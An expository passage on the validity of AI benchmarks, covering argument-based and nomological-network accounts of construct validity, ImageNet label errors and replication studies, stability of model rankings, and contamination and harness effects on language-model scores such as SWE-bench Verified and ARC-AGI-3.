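To use the model, the clinic needs a rule, such as sending a message to a nurse immediately if the model marks it urgent and otherwise leaving it until the next day. Freiesleben and Zezulka take three conditions for such a rule from Kane: it has to reflect the costs and benefits of each action, treat relevant groups fairly, and have no undesirable wider effects compared with other rules.

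Suppose 20 in every 1,000 messages are urgent. A program that marks every message routine is right 98% of the time but useless. Accuracy gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a false alarm that wastes a minute of a nurse's time, so the clinic would need a measure that weights these errors differently. It would also have to compare error rates for patients who write in their second language with those for everyone else. Using the program might also lead patients to exaggerate their symptoms to get a faster reply, much as school tests can change what teachers teach.

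Even conclusive evidence that the model understands English would not settle any of this. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with Kane that a sound interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a use, and that a bad use does not refute the interpretation. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, goes further. He calls the two concerns incompatible and thinks that using the word "validity" for both has held back theory and practice. Separating the two also makes practical sense for benchmarks, because the people who build a benchmark can collect evidence about what its scores mean, but only the clinic knows its patients and how a mistake would harm them.

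### Inferences from low scores

Low scores need as much care to interpret as high ones. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used survey data on 4,242 American families to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. One possible conclusion is that people's lives are inherently unpredictable.

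Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that this conclusion also requires models varied enough, and data plentiful enough, for the best model to come close to the best possible one. The survey must also have recorded the factors that matter. The teams did use many methods, but they had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the children and their families also found causes that the survey had missed, such as the strong support from people outside her immediate family that helped one girl get better grades than predicted. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor. By the same logic, a model's low score on a language benchmark is weak evidence that it lacks an ability until somebody has ruled out other explanations, such as an unfamiliar answer format.

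### What gives a word like "reasoning" its meaning

Conceptualising an ability requires a theory of it, and psychologists disagree about what kind. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts, using reasoning as its main example, and defends Cronbach and Meehl's.

On their account, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in a network of predicted relations, which they called a nomological network. The network specifies which observable tasks involve reasoning and how reasoning should relate to other abilities. Test scores that follow these predictions support the claim that the test measures reasoning.

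Freiesleben proposes starting with a network psychologists already have, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top that accounts for the correlations between the abilities. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. They would check that its items represent the task and that its results agree with those of other benchmarks for the same task. If the score is meant to predict something practical, such as how well a model fills in tax forms, they would test that prediction too. A weighted average of the task scores would then give a score for reasoning.

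After that, researchers would compare scores for different abilities across many models. In convergent analysis, they check whether reasoning scores rise with scores for abilities that should be related, such as working memory. In discriminant analysis, they check whether reasoning scores are uncorrelated with scores for abilities that should be separate, such as emotional intelligence (Freiesleben's example).

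When the scores contradict the network, the benchmark, the theory or both may be wrong. For example, some studies suggest that language models reason very well but have poor working memory, contrary to what the human theory predicts. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for building them are still immature. That is a reasonable starting point, but a researcher who always blames the benchmark will never find out that the theory is wrong. The theory may well be wrong about language models, since it describes people. Freiesleben accepts this but defends starting from the human theory, partly because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway.

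The psychologist Samuel Messick proposed a different account of validity in 1989, and Kane later refined it into the argument-based approach that Freiesleben and Zezulka use. On this account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports each inference people draw from a score, and on the consequences of acting on it. Researchers can assess this without deciding whether reasoning exists inside the test-taker. Freiesleben objects that the account does little to explain what reasoning is. Two teams could carefully defend tests that measure different things and call both tests of reasoning.

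These two accounts differ less than they seem to. Kane accepts that claims about theoretical abilities typically need a network, and Freiesleben expects the network account to need Kane's ideas to address the legal and ethical effects of scores. A researcher can use a network to define the ability and Kane's procedure to check what people infer from the scores.

The causal account that Denny Borsboom and two colleagues set out in 2004 is stricter. A test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both requirements, since temperature is real and changes in it move the mercury. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models. Researchers studying their internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers, but these are far from a mechanism for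 general reasoning. A strict follower of Borsboom could conclude that people should stop attributing reasoning to models. Freiesleben would keep the word because it helps people describe and predict what models do.

One of Borsboom's two objections to networks is that few psychological terms, if any, can be picked out unambiguously by their relations to other terms. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are sparse because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas it is easy to run more benchmarks on the same models. But more benchmarks only provide more data, and the main thing missing for language models is theory.

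Borsboom also objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that a real causal structure would produce correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. This concedes much of Borsboom's point, because a test can meet a necessary condition and still measure something else. If the answers to two reasoning benchmarks had leaked into the training data of the same models, scores on the two would probably correlate strongly, and the benchmarks would pass the convergent check. Detecting this problem requires evidence about how models arrive at their answers. One can accept Borsboom's case for such evidence without accepting his view of what abilities are.

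Psychologists have also struggled to use networks in practice. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, writes that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity in this way, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Benchmark makers who borrow the method can't assume that psychology has worked out how to use it routinely.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

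Many useful claims do not need a theory of an ability. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes constructs, such as mathematical reasoning, from criteria, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook.

Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Someone who claims that it will also do well on textbook problems can check whether Olympiad scores predict textbook scores. If they do, the prediction is useful even without an agreed definition of mathematical reasoning. The claim that the model reasons like a human expert needs much more evidence, because expert reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability.

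Salaudeen and colleagues sort the evidence for a claim into five kinds:

- Content validity: does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: do its scores agree with an accepted standard, or predict the outcome of interest?
- Construct validity: does it measure the intended ability and nothing else?
- External validity: do the results hold in other settings?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people interpret and use the scores?

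How much evidence a claim needs for each kind of validity depends on how far the claim goes beyond what the benchmark measures. When a GPQA score supports a claim only about GPQA-style questions, construct and criterion validity are trivially satisfied. It remains to show that the test covers the range of such questions and that the result holds in other settings.

Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as their main example. It has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with doctorates get only about 65% of them right. They consider three claims that a high score might be used to support. They find reasonable support for the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in these sciences. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences needs more evidence, since GPQA covers only three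 fields and one format. They find little support for the claim that it has general reasoning abilities, because nobody had shown that GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning, or that the questions test reasoning and not memory of facts. They describe these ratings as subjective and base them only on the evidence in the original GPQA paper.

*Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), reduces the framework to three questions: what is somebody claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? Although the work is careful, the brief makes a stronger claim for GPQA than the research paper it summarizes. The brief credits the benchmark with "demonstrating generalization" to other graduate-level assessments, while the paper describes GPQA's generalizability as unverified because nobody had compared the benchmark with other multiple-choice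 science tests.

Distinguishing criteria from constructs lets the clinic avoid most of its difficulties. It needs to know what share of urgent messages the model flags and how many routine ones it flags by mistake, not whether the model understands English. Staff can measure both rates on a sample of the clinic's own messages that nurses have labelled. A GLUE score of 90 could at most help the clinic choose which models to try. Salaudeen and colleagues would want strong evidence here, since they use medical triage as an example of a claim that needs stringent conditions and independent replication, whereas a claim about puzzle games could pass with less. They also recommend that the people involved agree on an acceptable level of risk in advance and publish the reasons for their decision.

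The framework is less helpful when a claim is about a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues consider an explicit nomological network vital for such claims and say that AI research does not yet have one.

### How often benchmark makers supply the evidence

*Measuring what Matters* provides the most extensive information on current practice, and *The Benchmark Trap* uses its figures on 445 benchmarks. The review team started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened the titles and abstracts of these and kept 522. Then 29 experts excluded another 77 and answered a fixed set of questions about each of the remaining 445.

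| What the reviewers recorded | Share |
|---|---|
| The article defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (among articles that give one) | 47.8% |
| The article gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| It compares results with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| It compares models with people | 32.4% |
| It uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

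The last figure in the table concerns generalisation, the easiest of the four inferences to check. It shows that 84% of the articles reported neither a margin of error nor a test of whether one model's lead over another was more than chance.

Many benchmarks also reuse data. In the review's detailed results, 42.6% take data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% from human exams and other existing sources. The combined share must therefore be at least 42.6%, although the review's headline figure for reuse from earlier benchmarks or human exams is 38.2%. A team that reuses data has little control over which cases the data cover, and models may already have seen the answers in training.

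Few of the reviewed articles directly checked whether a score predicts performance in practice. According to the review, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. However, the appendix shows 23 articles that made this comparison and 119 whose benchmarks the reviewers already considered realistic, and the percentage apparently counts both.

The reviewers judged that the claims in 435 articles were consistent with the scope of each article's own definition, and that the claims in 18 were not. This is some evidence that benchmark creators don't routinely claim more than they set out to measure. It is a fairly weak test, though, because a team that defines its subject broadly as "reasoning" can make broad claims about reasoning and still be consistent.

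On their web page about *Measuring what Matters*, the researchers say that most benchmarks "don't measure what matters". Their review cannot establish that, because a lack of evidence that a benchmark is valid does not show that it is invalid.

The review has other limits, several of which the team acknowledges. It leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The automatic screening may have excluded relevant articles, although in a check of 50 it wrongly excluded only one. Most articles had a single main reviewer. When two people independently reviewed the same 46 articles, their answers to 30 questions agreed 68.1% of the time on average.

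The two reviewers agreed least on some of the most important questions. They agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether an article defined what its benchmark measured, a yes-or-no question on which two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. The figure of 78.2% for benchmarks with a definition is therefore very uncertain. Some of the disagreement may be due to the review's instructions, and some may be due to articles so vague that two experts could disagree about whether they contained a definition.

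## Whether a score holds on new data

Researchers can test generalisation and extrapolation directly by running the same models on newly collected data. Several teams have done so for ImageNet. They mostly treat the 50,000 validation images as the original test, since the labels of the official test images are still secret. They mostly report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's best guess matches the official label.

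### Wrong and missing labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. For ImageNet, they compared a trained model's predictions with the official labels and picked out 5,440 pictures whose labels looked doubtful. They showed each picture to five workers on Mechanical Turk, who could choose the official label, the model's label, both or neither. For 2,916 pictures, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three of the five workers chose the official label alone.

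The true number is probably higher, because nobody checked the other 44,560 pictures. But the 2,916 include 597 pictures in which most workers saw both objects, so their official labels were incomplete but not wrong.

Incomplete labels are the larger problem. ImageNet gives each picture only one label, but a photograph of a desk may also show a monitor, a keyboard and a lamp. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate from *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) that about 20% of the pictures have several plausible labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set and put the share at 33.3%. They also judged about 12% of the official labels to be wrong, and found nothing from any of the 1,000 categories in 3.8% of the pictures.

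The estimates differ partly because some people searched the images more closely than others. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every object. The annotators labelled things a few dozen pixels wide, which they could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings. The team then limited the task to objects that stand out at first glance. Whether a set of labels is complete therefore depends on which objects researchers decide to count.

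The contest's top-5 rule was a rough remedy for pictures with several objects, but the schnauzer example showed how badly it can misjudge answers.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, tried a better remedy. They collected candidate labels from several models, asked five people whether each one applied, and counted a model's top prediction as correct if it was among the accepted labels. Each extra point of accuracy on the official labels came with 0.86 of a point on the new ones for the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 for the stronger half. Much of the later progress on ImageNet therefore did not carry over to the better labels.

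Most ImageNet pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that recognised every object and named one at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that models had learned which of several correct answers ImageNet's labelling procedure tends to favour.

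The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a search for "desktop computer" may well return pictures in which the computer is prominent, and naming the most prominent object is reasonable. But the two slopes point the same way and do not depend on this comparison.

When models score near the top of the scale, label errors account for much of their apparent remaining error. *When does dough become a bagel?* examined the answers marked wrong for a few top models and found that nearly half were correct. Another 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers, so the models still had something to learn, but the official score counted both kinds as errors.

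Label errors matter less for comparisons between similar models. Northcutt and colleagues found the same ranking after they corrected or removed the wrong labels. On the mislabelled pictures, however, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger models had apparently learned the dataset's systematic mistakes. If the share of mislabelled pictures rose by just 6%, the small network ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

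Rankings are less likely to hold when models were trained in different ways. In Volkov and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, gains 5.1 points from the new labels, while EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels, gains 0.05. EVA-02 stays first of the ten models, but EfficientNetV2, also trained on ImageNet's labels, falls from third to fifth, behind two versions of SigLIP2, which were trained on captioned pictures. Part of EfficientNetV2's original lead over them came from having learned the quirks of ImageNet's labels.

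### A second test set from the same source

Even if all the labels were correct, a model might not do as well on new pictures of the same kind. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

They took new pictures from the photo-sharing website Flickr, using only those uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers, shown grids of 48 pictures, again marked those that belonged to each category. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency.

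The team mixed some of the original validation pictures into the grids to estimate their selection frequencies too. For each category, it chose ten new pictures with roughly the same spread of frequencies as the originals. It then checked all 10,000 pictures by hand and removed the wrong ones.

All the models scored much lower on the new pictures, most of them by 11 to 14 percentage points. These are some of the results, with each model's rank among all those the team tested.

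| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 11.9 | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 11.8 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

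The best model, from 2018, had a top-5 accuracy of 96% on the old pictures and 90% on the new ones. Models from about five years earlier had done about as well on the old pictures, since 90% is between the winning scores of 2013 and 2014.

Chance cannot explain drops of this size. For PNASNet's 82.9% on 50,000 pictures, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.829 \times 0.171}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0017,$$

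which gives a 95% margin of about 0.33 points either way. For its 72.2% on 10,000 pictures, the standard error is about 0.0045 and the margin 0.88 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then

$$\sqrt{0.0017^2 + 0.0045^2} \approx 0.0048,$$

or about half a point, and the drop of 10.7 points is about 22 times as large. Even at an accuracy of 50%, where the margins are widest, they would be only 0.44 points for 50,000 pictures and 0.98 for 10,000.

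The order of the models hardly changed. A straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old one well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2 .$$

Because the slope is greater than 1, a model that leads another by ten points on the original pictures leads it by about eleven on the new ones.

### Overfitting or different pictures

Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's error on the old test set $S$ and the new test set $S'$ into three parts. If $D$ and $D'$ are the distributions behind the two sets, and $L$ is the error rate, then

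$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}) .$$

The first bracket is the effect of reusing the test set. Researchers had tested their ideas on the same 50,000 pictures for years and kept whatever raised the score, so their models might suit those pictures better than others of the same kind. The middle bracket is distribution shift, a systematic difference between the old pictures and the new. The last bracket is sampling error on the new pictures, which is too small to matter.

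The newest models' gains on the old pictures grew slightly on the new ones. This is evidence against the usual suspicion in machine learning, that reuse of the old pictures had inflated the scores. Reuse should have affected the newest models most, because their designers could draw on the most earlier results. Their gains should then have shrunk on the new pictures.

The team found a stronger version of the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories. Experiments on CIFAR-10 take little compute, so researchers have probably tuned their models to it more than to ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, but the slope was 1.69 and the best model's accuracy fell the least.

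Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same number of points, a form of overfitting that the slope would not reveal. They suggest that reuse may have done so little harm because researchers learn too little from each result to fit their models to particular pictures, or because the models they try are too similar for the choice among them to matter much. The experiments gave little reason to prefer either explanation.

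The case for distribution shift is stronger because Recht and colleagues could produce it deliberately. They made two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, changing only the rule for selecting images.

| Rule for choosing the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
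| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The team checked the picture labels in all three sets, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. This is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest post-AlexNet convolutional networks in the study.

The first row was odd, though, because the original pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the new ones should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this to noise in the selection frequencies and explained it with two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and the other fair. Somebody flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads all ten times. Their record matches that of the rigged coins, but they would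 soon land tails if flipped again.

A selection frequency is also a noisy measurement, because only about ten workers judged each picture. Most of the Flickr pictures were less clear examples of their category than ImageNet's, which had already passed one selection. If a Flickr picture and an ImageNet picture had the same high measured frequency, the Flickr picture's was therefore more likely to have been raised by chance.

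Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per picture and got 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

On this estimate, about two-thirds of the drop came from the way Recht and colleagues matched new pictures to old ones. Overfitting can therefore account for at most the few remaining points, which further weakens the case for it. But the original score remains doubtful as a measure of how well models recognise objects, because a difference of 4.5 points in how often workers selected the pictures was enough to lower accuracy by about eight points.

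Labelling mistakes may explain some of the rest. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 pictures are mislabelled. They counted how often two very different models agree with each other but not with the label, then subtracted how often the same two models make the same mistake on the original pictures. The estimate assumes that the models make the same mistake no more often on the new pictures, which is doubtful if those pictures are harder.

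Shankar and colleagues tested whether people also do worse on the new pictures. In a year-long experiment, they trained five people in ImageNet's categories and compared them with a wide range of models, allowing for several correct labels per picture. The five people were as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original, while all the models did worse. Only the latest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five overall. On the 590 object categories, people were 4 percentage points more accurate than the best model on the original pictures and 10 points more accurate on the new ones.

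This result may be compatible with the finding that Mechanical Turk workers selected the new pictures less often. The workers were scanning grids of 48 pictures, whereas the five labellers had trained for the task, so the new pictures may be harder to recognise at a glance but no harder for someone who knows the categories.

Both results count against the claim that ResNet's performance in 2015 was super-human. Its top-5 error was about 1.5 points below that of one trained person, but Recht and colleagues changed models' top-5 accuracy by 10 points just by choosing the pictures differently.

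### Pictures from other sources

Recht and colleagues tried to change as little as possible, but accuracy can fall much further when researchers change the pictures on purpose. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) cites drops of 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet, a test set of objects photographed at varied angles and rotations and against varied backgrounds.

Other researchers corrupt the original validation pictures, for instance with random noise or a pattern that looks like falling snow. Standard ImageNet models do considerably worse on these too. Recht and colleagues consider such failures less puzzling than those they found on ImageNetV2, because ImageNet contains few pictures of falling snow, whereas ImageNetV2 contains nothing obviously new.

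Accuracy also falls on pictures of toys and drawings of objects. In Volkov and colleagues' relabelled data, EfficientNetV2 is 9.8 points less accurate on these pictures than on single-label pictures overall, while GPT-5.4 is 2.3 points less accurate. EfficientNetV2 is still more accurate than GPT-5.4 on toys and drawings, at 79.0% against 75.6%.

The country a photograph comes from is another source of shift. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shreya Shankar and colleagues estimated that about 45% of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States. Stoves, houses and wedding clothes look different from country to country, and an average dominated by one country can hide poor results in others.

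New labels do not remove this bias. Volkov and colleagues' annotators came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia. They had to study some categories online, such as "abaya", a loose robe that many Muslim women wear. The team acknowledges that it may have missed cultural nuance.

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, investigated what ImageNet would have been like if nobody had looked at the pictures while choosing them. From LAION, a public collection of 400 million web pictures and their accompanying text, they kept pictures whose text contained the name of an ImageNet category and closely matched its definition. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 pictures in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

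Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet. Their accuracy fell another 5 to 10 points when categories were weighted by their frequency in LAIONet instead of equally, as in ImageNet.

LAIONet's pictures do not seem to be harder in general. The scores of CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and captions, differed by only 2 points between LAIONet and ImageNet. Shirali and Hardt also used CLIP to choose LAIONet's pictures, however, which weakens this evidence. The datasets differ more clearly in variety. In almost two-thirds of the categories, LAIONet's pictures resemble one another significantly less than ImageNet's do, and the models do worst in the categories where the pictures vary most.

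Shirali and Hardt attribute this to how people select images. A worker who sees the whole picture can reject it because it looks unusual. Selecting by a short caption preserves most of the variety, because the caption reveals little about how the picture looks. An ImageNet score therefore measures performance on pictures that several workers readily agreed on.

### Stable rankings as a defence of benchmarks

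Absolute accuracy changed in nearly all these tests, but the ranking of the models mostly stayed the same. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is the most prominent defender of benchmarks on these grounds. He is also somewhat critical of them, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

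Early support came from a 2019 study in which Kornblith and colleagues retrained 16 ImageNet models on other image datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the models' ranking as almost perfectly preserved. Salaudeen and Hardt are more cautious. They note that rankings did not replicate cleanly on some smaller and older datasets, although ImageNet accuracy still correlated strongly with accuracy on those datasets.

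All the tests so far use ImageNet's pictures, its categories, its way of labelling or models trained on it. The rankings might have held only because of these links. Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset called ImageNot to remove them. It has 1,000 categories, none of them in ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. A program chose the pictures from a larger version of LAION by their captions, and nobody checked the labels.

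They then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to much more recent networks, from scratch on ImageNot. To keep the comparison fair, they gave every design the same tuning budget and adjusted only a few settings. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Nine models can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so the match is very unlikely to be chance.

The relative gains were similar too. Accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 0.57 for AlexNet to 0.85 for the best model, and on the much noisier ImageNot from about 0.4 to about 0.6. The best model therefore improved on AlexNet by almost the same factor on both:

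$$\frac{0.85}{0.57} \approx 1.49, \qquad \frac{0.6}{0.4} = 1.5 .$$

Salaudeen and Hardt infer that researchers could have made the same progress with a very different dataset, even one with poor labels. If so, many of ImageNet's faults did little harm to its main use, which was to find out which model designs were better.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how accuracy can fall while the order stays the same. Each picture has a difficulty $\tau$ and each model $j$ has a skill $s_j$. The model classifies the picture correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

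$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right).$$

A harder test set has a larger $\mu$, which lowers every model's accuracy. The ranking does not change, because the more skilled model has the higher accuracy for any $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Recht and colleagues do not claim that this is the true explanation, but it shows that a stable ranking would require the same kind of skill to matter on both test sets. If the second set tests a different skill, a model's rank on the first may not predict its rank on the second.

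*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) describes an experiment with 500 randomly generated convolutional networks, each trained from scratch on several datasets. Networks with low error on ImageNet also did well on a dataset of insects, but they tended to do worse on one called Powerline.

This result is compatible with Salaudeen and Hardt's, because they chose nine designs that had become popular and marked a notable change in how people built networks. A design that works only on ImageNet is unlikely to become popular, so the ranking of these nine may be more stable than that of a random sample. The nine also differ widely in accuracy, which makes their order easier to reproduce than that of nine close competitors.

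Salaudeen and Hardt study benchmarks as a tool for advancing science, and they warn against assuming the same robustness when people use scores to measure a model's capabilities. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* similarly distinguishes among a benchmark's ordering of models, the level of their scores and the construct it is supposed to measure. Hardt defends the ordering, while critics mostly attack what people conclude from the level or the construct.

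This defence is a large concession, because if only the ordering of models can be trusted, "80% accurate" is not a fact about a model. Given the average changes that Recht and colleagues found, a model that scores 80% on the original ImageNet pictures would score about 82%, 77% or 68% on new ones, depending on how the new pictures were chosen.

The drop in accuracy doesn't change the conclusion that ResNet is a better design than AlexNet, since ResNet wins on all three sets, but it matters to someone who wants to know how often ResNet will make mistakes in a product. It also matters for claims that machines have matched or passed people, because those claims depend on accuracy itself and not just on how models rank. In Shankar and colleagues' experiment, people were as accurate on the new pictures as on the old ones while models were less accurate, so the gap between people and models changed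 even though the order of the models barely did.

### Contamination and harnesses in current models

Hardt's evidence comes from experiments in which the competing designs had the same training data. Developers of large language models train them on different and mostly undisclosed collections of web text, so outsiders don't know which test items or close copies a model has already seen. Hardt, the best-known defender of rankings, warns in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that this contamination skews comparisons and threatens the validity of rankings. He agrees that the ImageNet results do not simply carry over to language models, because a weaker model can come out ahead if its training included more practice on similar tasks.

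SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that a model has to fix, shows how hard it is to keep answers away from models. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on this benchmark. The test environment mistakenly contained each project's full history, including later changes, so the model could look up the solutions. This leak during the test inflated the score just as contaminated training data would.

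In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Some of the problems had appeared in the training data of leading models. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

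Faulty tests and contamination can reinforce each other. A faulty test may reject a programmer's correct but unexpected bug fix, yet it will accept the original fix from a model that has memorized it. Northcutt and colleagues found a similar problem in ImageNet, where larger networks reproduced the wrong labels.

Current scores also depend on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and software used to run the model. An ImageNet model takes a picture and returns a label, so there is little to vary. A model on SWE-bench must read files, run programs and edit code, and the harness determines how it can do this. The Decoder reports an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI in which changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15.

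Scores on simpler tests also vary with how the test is run. On GPQA-Diamond, a version of GPQA, one model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the settings. Epoch AI also ran the model GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through 15 companies that offer access to it. It scored around 80% with some companies and below 40% with others, partly because answers were cut off and settings were transmitted wrongly. Estimates of sampling error from the questions would not capture this variation, because the questions were the same each time.

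An even larger gap appeared in September 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's benchmark of interactive puzzle environments. People can solve all of the environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during long tasks.

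OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize uses 62.7% as the score for comparing Astra with other models. It said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence.

Both scores may be accurate, since each describes the model running on a particular harness. The higher one is relevant to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features, but it is a poor basis for comparing Astra with a rival tested on the standard harness. Recht and colleagues' new pictures lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts, so their ranking held. But a harness built around one company's features can raise that company's score without raising the others, which can change the ranking.

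## Whether solving the task shows understanding

Even an accurate score that holds on new data can be poor evidence of the ability a benchmark is named for, because a model may reach the right answers in an unintended way. Psychologists call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to small, unconscious movements by its questioners. The equivalent in a dataset is a shortcut, a feature that lets a model predict the right answer without having the ability the dataset is meant to test.

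Researchers have studied shortcuts most closely in natural language inference, which accounts for four of GLUE's nine tasks. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes a 2017 claim that solving natural language inference perfectly "entails human level understanding of language".

### An inference item worked by hand

GLUE's largest inference task, MNLI, was collected in much the same way as an older dataset, SNLI. Crowd workers read a sentence, the premise, and wrote three more, the hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) discusses an SNLI item with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

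| Correct label | Hypothesis | What the premise contributes | Clue in the hypothesis alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | One woman and two men make three people. | "at least" |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | It gives no reason for the selling. | a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Selling something means taking money for it. | "not" |

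A reader who does the work in the third column understands something about the scene. But someone who knew how crowd workers write could also get all three right from the last column, without reading the premise. Workers can write a false sentence most quickly by adding "not", and an uncertain one by adding a reason that the premise doesn't give.

The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as the example of a hypothesis entailed by a premise about two dogs in a field. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the finished dataset.

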